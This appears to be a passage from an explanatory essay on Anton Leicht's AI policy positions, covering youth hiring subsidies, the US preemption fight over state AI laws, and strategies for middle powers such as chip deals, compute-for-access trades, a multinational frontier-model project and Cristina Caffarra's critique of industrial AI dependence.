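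Three of Leicht and Ball's proposals are meant to be useful whatever happens. The government would shift some tax from payrolls to investment in AI, so that the tax code stops favouring machines over people. It would support training programmes designed with local employers who need the skills now. It would get much better data, including usage data from AI developers. Leicht and Ball don't trust developers to interpret that data for everyone else, because the developers' revenue depends on selling to white-collar employers.

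The riskier proposal is a subsidy for hiring young people. In its simplest version, employers could deduct 50% of the wage of someone starting a first job or entering a new industry, and the share would fall by ten percentage points a year over five years. The scheme would expire after perhaps a decade. American employers can already deduct wages as a business expense, so the subsidy would have to be an extra deduction or a credit to have any effect.

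The subsidy is supposed to fix a coordination problem. Each company saves money by letting agents do junior work, and hopes that somebody else will train the next generation. If they all do this, few experienced people will be left to supervise the agents.

Leicht and Ball admit that the subsidy distorts the labour market, that employers might exploit it if the government's data are poor, and that it fails if companies don't need human supervisors. On ChinaTalk, Leicht conceded that it might be "a bridge to nowhere", in which case, he said, the government could expand it into something like a jobs guarantee. This is a strange fallback, because he and Ball warn against jobs guarantees in their plan, though they also say they might have to change course.

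They would pay for it by raising the corporate income tax, which collects money wherever AI's profits end up. They reject a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, because it would punish a company that keeps its staff and gives them AI tools. They also oppose government stakes in AI developers. Leicht worries that a government with stakes in those developers would want them to beat everyone else. Leicht and Ball accept that a consumption tax might raise money just as well, but they think voters would see it on every bill and wouldn't feel that the winners were paying their share.

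### The fight over state laws

Public anger has already affected a big fight over federal preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation. According to R Street's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, it would have barred states and cities from enforcing any law that specifically targeted AI or automated decision systems. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* says it would have eliminated nearly all targeted state regulation and "replaced it with nothing". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

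The opposition came from both parties. According to Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Republican Senator Ted Cruz proposed the Senate version, and his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn led the campaign to defeat it. *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* (2025) describes how state attorneys general from both parties also fought it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene later named preemption among the few issues behind her break with Trump.

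Republicans tried again on 20 November, seeking to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Bullock (2025) describes this as a last-minute attempt. Six days later, Leicht published *The Night Before Preemption*, which covers three dynamics to watch. The attempt soon failed. Leicht later concluded that a single influential legislator could block such a move, and that each failed attempt used up goodwill.

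On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. According to Bateman, Leicht and colleagues, it directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, agencies to look for ways to withhold grants, and the White House to draft a bill for Congress. Leicht thought the order's success depended on whether Congress passed a law, and that the order was more likely to make opponents wait for the midterms. According to Lawfare, states kept their formal powers but now had financial reasons to hold back from using them.

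Congress's most serious attempt since then has been the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026. It would require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, unions opposed it, and most safety groups rejected it too.

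In December 2026, the dispute over federal preemption of state AI laws is still unresolved. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move on preemption since the executive order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats won the midterms. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight.

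### Why attention may produce bad laws

In January 2026 Leicht divided the coming fight into three phases. He expected deadlock until the midterms, because Democrats could get at least as good a deal afterwards and campaign on the issue in the meantime. A short window for a deal would open in early 2027, when few members of Congress would still be content to do nothing. It would close late that year, as presidential candidates began attacking rivals in their own parties over AI.

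Leicht was right about the deadlock. But he had also urged preemption's supporters to offer strict, narrow regulation in return, and the June draft came fairly close to that bargain without winning over the Democrats, which suggests that a good offer may not be enough when one side gains by waiting.

Leicht doesn't assume that a law passed in 2027 would be good, because Congress might trade broad preemption for a few rules about whatever harms are in the news. He advises safety advocates to build their ideas into popular causes. For instance, a child-safety bill could require tests of whether models flatter or deceive their users, which would also help with more advanced systems.

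That April, Leicht argued more generally in *Seductive Salience* that once an AI issue becomes prominent, people attach their existing grievances to it, and its fate depends more on the economy and the national mood than on anything AI has done. That is acceptable when the goal is to block something. The moratorium's opponents ranged from Nashville artists to people who fear human extinction, and they only had to agree that they disliked it, but afterwards they couldn't agree on what they wanted instead.

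He therefore sorts issues by how much precision they need. Large-scale redistribution can't pass without public pressure, so advocates should prepare decent proposals before the pressure comes. Frontier safety rules can do harm if Congress gets the details wrong, so he would keep them out of campaigns for as long as possible. He admits that this delays the public's say, which troubles him, but he argues that elected officials should first get a chance to produce something voters can judge.

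### The case for pressure

Many supporters of regulation think companies will bargain seriously only if the public forces them to. *Friendly Fire*, an essay critical of the super PAC Leading the Future, describes the real choice as between state standards and "federal nothing".

The preemption fight supports this view. In 2025, Republicans in Congress offered no federal rules in exchange for the moratorium. After the Senate rejected it 99–1, LawAI concluded that any new attempt would probably need real federal policy attached, and the next major draft included audits. Opponents got a better offer by refusing the first one, and it's hard to see how quiet negotiation would have got them that.

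Leicht can point to the government's response to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. He told ChinaTalk that the model alarmed senior officials, including the Treasury secretary, and that they intervened without waiting for voters. But he thinks the resulting rules focus too heavily on hacking, so officials acting out of fear can also make imprecise policy.

Leicht accepts that campaigning for public attention is rational if the industry refuses every compromise, but he thinks the safety side now has enough money and access to negotiate without a public fight. He also warns companies that a few more months without rules could lead to much harsher ones later.

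*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports experiments in several countries in which political messages about AI and automation changed which policies people preferred but made them less willing to take part in political action. The messages also reduced support for extreme petitions. Public pressure may therefore be harder to build than its advocates hope and less explosive than Leicht fears.

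The disagreement also depends on the kind of policy. Transparency rules and audits might pass without much public attention, but Leicht wrote in February 2025 that a slowdown was unlikely to pass on expert consensus alone. Since November 2026 he has wanted governments to be able to impose a slowdown, and by his earlier reasoning that would need public support.

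## What does he advise countries without a leading AI developer to do?

Most countries have no say in American fights over preemption or slowdowns, and no frontier developer of their own to regulate. Leicht thinks these countries are heading for a bad deal. He told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that AI's risks will reach them whatever they do, while most of the benefits will go elsewhere.

Countries without a leading AI developer might still get richer, but Leicht thinks they will lose bargaining power. American developers can use their best models to build better ones, and American companies that get each model first can patent discoveries and improve their products sooner. Leicht admits that a few months' lead matters little while a new product takes two years to produce, but it would matter more if AI sped up manufacturing too. At some point the US government could cut off a country's access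 to American AI without much harm to itself, and that country would struggle to refuse a demand for land or a military base.

In *The Awareness Gap*, from June 2025, he criticized governments that hadn't noticed how fast AI was moving. He feared they would react late and accept Chinese infrastructure on bad terms, or try to slow AI down. Some countries might lose jobs to AI without being able to tax the American companies behind it, leaving them short of money for welfare. He didn't expect a single shock to alert them, because they would fall behind gradually. Visits from AI executives didn't help, since European officials suspected a sales pitch. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, he complained that people worry less about AI the further they live from the labs, when they should worry more.

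### Owning a bottleneck

In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* (January 2025), Leicht first advised countries to leave model-building to others and find a bottleneck, something that stays scarce when intelligence becomes abundant. For example, an AI system may design a vaccine, but making it still requires a plant. He listed chip-making equipment, industrial data, robotics and highly automated factories as bottlenecks, and thought Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands were among the countries well placed to follow this advice.

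A useful industry gives AI companies a reason to sell to a country. Leicht also wanted Washington to have a reason to protect that country. He thought of AI as multiplying whatever a country can already make. If AI doubles what each factory produces, an alliance with twice as many factories gains twice as much, so America should want German and Japanese industry on its side as it competes with China. AI might also help America rebuild its own factories, but Leicht doubted that American officials would bet on this happening fast enough in a close race.

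He thought politicians could win support for this plan at home. They could tell German voters that their country should get better at what it already does, and that it would still have better factories if AI fell short of expectations.

### Chip controls and Pax Silica

Chip export controls are US rules on which countries and companies may buy advanced AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers with different limits on chip imports. The Trump administration rescinded it that May.

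Leicht wrote about the rule mainly as a test of whether governments were paying attention. It put India in the second tier and split the European Union between tiers, which threatened any joint European project. He expected outrage and saw almost none from national leaders. The United Arab Emirates, which had money for chips and energy to run them, did better and negotiated a deal that the old rule would have blocked.

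In the same essay, Leicht warned that Washington might next restrict where companies could host a model's weights (its trained parameters) or who could use models over the internet. He thought the Trump administration wasn't yet inclined to do this, but within a year it had restricted foreign use of two models.

He has said less about whether America should sell chips to China. One argument for selling is that China will otherwise build its own. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that this argument doesn't help Europe, which would go without chips if America didn't sell to it.

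In December 2025 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, announced Pax Silica, a group of countries that would trade chips, minerals and manufacturing for access to American AI. CEPA's *Pax Silica* lists Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia among the early signatories and calls the commitments vague. In remarks the Hudson Institute published as *Pax Silica*, Helberg welcomed Qatar and the Emirates and said he expected India to follow.

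Leicht mostly approved. In *Forging a Pax Silica* he argues that an alliance built on things each side needs will survive a change of government better than one built on shared values. He doubted that a Democratic president would give away advanced AI either.

But he worried that Washington would keep bringing other disputes into technology deals. That same week it had reportedly halted a technology agreement with Britain to win concessions on unrelated matters. America was also trying to rebuild at home the same industries it wanted its allies to provide. An ally won't expand if it expects to lose its main customer, and it may be training a competitor if it shares its technology. European machinery exporters had already experienced this with China.

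### Importing the best models

Bottlenecks give a country something to trade. In *Import Imperatives* (February 2026), Leicht argues that it should ask for reliable access to the best American models in return. He expects small differences in quality to matter, as they do for trading firms that pay heavily to be microseconds faster. A country's cyber defenders also need models as good as the ones attackers use. A week later, in *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argued that middle powers could even lead the race to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies.

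Leicht wants governments that import AI to be clear about which of three dangers they are addressing. First, an AI company may raise its prices, as any software company might, so a country needs to be able to switch to another model. Second, the company may ration supply, because running a model uses computing power it could sell to others. Nobody can stockpile AI, so a country needs several suppliers and some data centres at home. Third, the exporter may cut the country off. Leicht thinks this is unlikely because it would ruin the exporter's reputation, but he still wants secure data centres for national security work and a weaker model, perhaps from the French company Mistral, as a shared European fallback.

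He wants governments to give such national champions only limited support. A government that has funded one may believe it has dealt with the problem, and may then make companies use an inferior product to keep the champion in business. He jokes that French civil servants spend the first five minutes of every meeting logging into a home-grown video service before giving up and using the phone.

### Attracting part of a lab

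After the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026 and declared it a supply chain risk, some Europeans suggested that the company move to Europe. Leicht explained in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* why it couldn't. Anthropic had about a million Amazon chips coming online at one American project, while Europe's public supercomputing network had roughly 57,000 AI chips. The EU's planned "AI Gigafactories" wouldn't open before 2028. If Anthropic left, Washington could stop it from using its American data centres. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* reaches the same conclusion.

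Leicht thought allies should try to attract part of a developer's business instead. A country that hosts a developer's data centre can cut the power if the developer breaks a promise of access. The country may also collect some corporate tax as AI erodes its revenue from workers' income tax.

He thinks Europe would have to change a lot to get this. He recommends faster permits for data centres, gas turbines and small nuclear reactors to power them, lower corporate taxes, and exemptions from copyright and data protection rules so that developers can train models as freely as in America. Pension funds could supply some of the capital. Even then, he thinks the EU is too small on its own and should start by partnering with Canada and, ideally, Britain.

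Leicht thinks Europe's regulators have also lost some of their power over technology companies. Companies used to put up with Europe's rules because its market was so valuable. But an extra software customer costs almost nothing to serve, whereas an extra AI customer uses scarce computing power, so AI developers have less reason to accept expensive conditions. Leicht makes this argument about regulation in general, but it is also a reason to avoid heavy compliance costs under the EU AI Act, the union's main AI law. He told 80,000 Hours that Europe could attract data centres with narrow exemptions and keep most of its rules.

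His advice on computing power has changed. In January 2025 he told countries to get only enough for essential uses. By the spring of 2026 he wanted them to host large American data centres, because the centres had become a source of bargaining power.

### The cut-off of June 2026

In *Cut Off* (13 May 2026), Leicht predicted that access to frontier AI would soon be scarce and selective. Anthropic had just limited Mythos to a few chosen companies because of its hacking abilities, and OpenAI had done something similar. He expected developers to restrict access further to stop rivals from training cheaper models on their outputs (distillation). He also expected computing power to be scarce and Washington to use any control over access for its own ends. He pictured each new model going first to American security agencies, then to trusted companies, and only months later to everyone else.

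A month later, on 12 June, the Trump administration put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, describes an order to end all foreign access, issued less than two weeks after Anthropic had offered Mythos to institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government also stopped OpenAI from releasing a model publicly. It later lifted both restrictions.

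*Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* notes that both Europeans and Americans lost access to Fable, because Anthropic disabled it for all users. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, took the episode as a lesson in never having only one option.

Leicht correctly predicted that Washington would soon decide who could use a frontier model, and that it would do so for security reasons. He was less accurate about the result, because he had expected Americans to keep the access that foreigners lost. There is also no sign that a shortage of computing power played a part, and the restrictions didn't last.

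He called the episode a "red herring" when 80,000 Hours asked about it a week later. His preferred policy by then was to trade computing power for access. A country would help an American developer build a large data centre within about two years, and the developer would promise to sell its models there whenever it sold them in America. If Washington tried to interfere, the developer would lobby against it to protect its investment. Leicht argued that Fable didn't test this idea because nobody had access, so no country was treated worse than America.

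This seems hasty. The order was aimed at foreigners, even though everyone lost the model. Leicht also said that such contracts protect against commercial discrimination and would do less when Washington has serious security fears. In those cases, he wants allies to adopt common security standards, including checks on companies' ties to China. So his main proposal would probably not have helped with the only cut-off that has happened.

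No one has shown that developers will keep such promises, either. Leicht said no existing deal included the guarantee he wanted, and that OpenAI had backed out of its part of the British agreement, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

### A $500 billion project

The cut-off made Leicht reconsider building a frontier model outside America, an idea he had rejected since 2025. In *The Moonshot*, from June 2026, he wrote that sceptics like him had dismissed it "too readily". He offered the essay both as a plan and as a demonstration of why the plan would never work.

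He estimates that a coalition would need about $500 billion over four years. Ideally, it would include the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan. The money would fund a company that worked like an American lab, and members would pay at the start with no way to get their money back. Each government would appoint one person to deal with the company and otherwise leave the engineers alone.

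The company would need some 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By comparison, *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) counts computing power equal to 79,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips in the G7 countries outside America, and more than a million in America. The engineers would also need American coding agents, at least at first, and Washington could block both the chips and the agents.

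Leicht sees problems with the cheaper plan of staying a few months behind the Americans and publishing the results. He thinks a developer that did this independently would spend almost as much as the leaders without ever having the best model to sell. One that copied the leaders would depend on seeing their work, which they increasingly hide. Staying a few months behind also wouldn't solve the problem if a lead of that length is what makes America so powerful.

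He doesn't expect the project to happen. He thinks every six months of delay will add at least $100 billion to the price, and that governments will always understand the problem too late. He would support it if governments truly wanted it and Washington had blocked deals that trade computing power for access.

### What ASML can buy

The coalition's best hope of getting chips would be ASML, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed for advanced chips. Because ASML is Dutch, the Netherlands is the middle power most likely to have a bottleneck worth owning.

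Leicht has suggested quite different ways to use the Dutch advantage in chipmaking machines. In January 2025 he wanted the Netherlands to offer America closer cooperation on chip supply in return for access to AI. That June he called restricting exports of the machines a "desperation move" that might not serve Dutch interests. In December he warned that the Dutch could sign away their advantage if they helped America learn to build the machines itself. By June 2026 he was suggesting that the coalition could limit supplies, or even threaten to sell some equipment to China, until America sold it enough chips. He thought the threat only had to work until the chips were running.

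In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj responds to Leicht's essay by arguing that ASML has given the Dutch almost no leverage. In past negotiations over export controls, having the company brought more American pressure, because Washington could retaliate through trade, finance and security. Leicht accepts that no AI policy can solve this. A threat to stop selling machines would also work slowly, since chipmakers would keep the ones they already have. ASML may help the Dutch get better terms in a trade that both sides want, but it can't protect them in a wider dispute with America.

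guywj would therefore combine ASML with South Korean memory chips, Japanese chip equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, and German industrial data, and use them to bargain for access before anyone spends $500 billion. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also argues that middle powers can keep meaningful choices only by acting together. Leicht had recommended joint negotiations too. But he expects Britain, South Korea and Japan to stay out of a joint model project because they value their own arrangements with Washington. If they stayed out of joint bargaining for the same reason, the coalition would lose the memory chips and much of the equipment.

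### Factories and American models

In the autumn of 2026, Leicht returned to the subject of industry in his essay *Alliance Engine*. He had long found "industrial AI" an uninspiring slogan, but now thought Europe could make the idea useful by connecting its factories to American frontier models.

Leicht described to 80,000 Hours how a factory might use an AI model to improve its production. The model suggests a better way to make a robot part, the factory tries it, and sensors send back the results so that the model can improve its suggestion. Such a factory needs adaptable equipment and skilled workers, and Leicht thinks it may be almost as hard to build as the model. He wants governments to screen foreign investment so that owners don't sell these plants too cheaply to buyers such as Jeff Bezos's company Prometheus.

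Cristina Caffarra, an economist who has worked on competition cases, thinks the plan would make Europe more dependent. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she says the plan asks governments to subsidise joint ventures with American labs and relax the rules on industrial data. She also rejects the term "middle power" for Europe as demeaning.

Her main objection is that the manufacturer's outside options, meaning what it could do without the supplier, get worse over time. Before signing, it can choose among suppliers. After a few years, one supplier's model may have absorbed the manufacturer's designs, prices and correspondence, and the manufacturer's production may run on infrastructure that the supplier chose. Leaving would then be very expensive, so the supplier could demand more of the profit. A contract wouldn't prevent this for long, because circumstances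 change in ways it doesn't cover.

In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, published in November, Caffarra compares the plan to Europe's experience with digital platforms. European businesses assumed that app stores would treat them fairly because a store needs apps, but there were only two app stores, with two million apps to choose from.

By Caffarra's account, the essay's answer is that integration commits both sides, so neither can expropriate the other. That works if the lab and the factory would be equally hard for each other to replace. But a lab with hundreds of industrial customers could lose one without much harm, and Leicht told 80,000 Hours that America could cut Europe off at much lower cost than Europe could impose in return. His plan is also hard to reconcile with *Import Imperatives*, where he wanted customers to be able to swap one model for another,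 because swapping would be difficult in a factory built around a single model.

Caffarra would rather Europe built its own infrastructure and made more use of open-weight models. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights. She argues that these models, many of them Chinese, have come much closer to the best American models and that European companies already use them. Open-weight models also limit what American developers can charge. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* compares a popular Chinese model at $1.15 per million tokens of output with an Anthropic model at $25.

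Leicht accepts part of this. He told Axios that Chinese open models would be an attractive back-up for some uses. But he expects them to fall further behind as American developers gain computing power and make their models harder to copy. He also thinks China might stop publishing its best models once other countries depend on them. Caffarra's plan would also need a lot of computing power that Europe doesn't yet have.

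Leicht's Carnegie colleagues argue that a country's strategy should depend on the size of that gap and the speed of progress. Winter-Levy and his co-authors combine the two into four scenarios, called "Chokepoint World", "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Adopt for Advantage". Leicht mostly writes for Chokepoint World, where progress is fast, the gap is large, and America has the ability and a reason to restrict its best models. Caffarra's advice makes more sense if the gap is small.

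The Carnegie paper argues that bottlenecks are worth having in almost every scenario, which supports the advice Leicht gave in January 2025. It also advises governments to keep their options open while the future is unclear, which is a reason to be careful about tying factories to a single American supplier.
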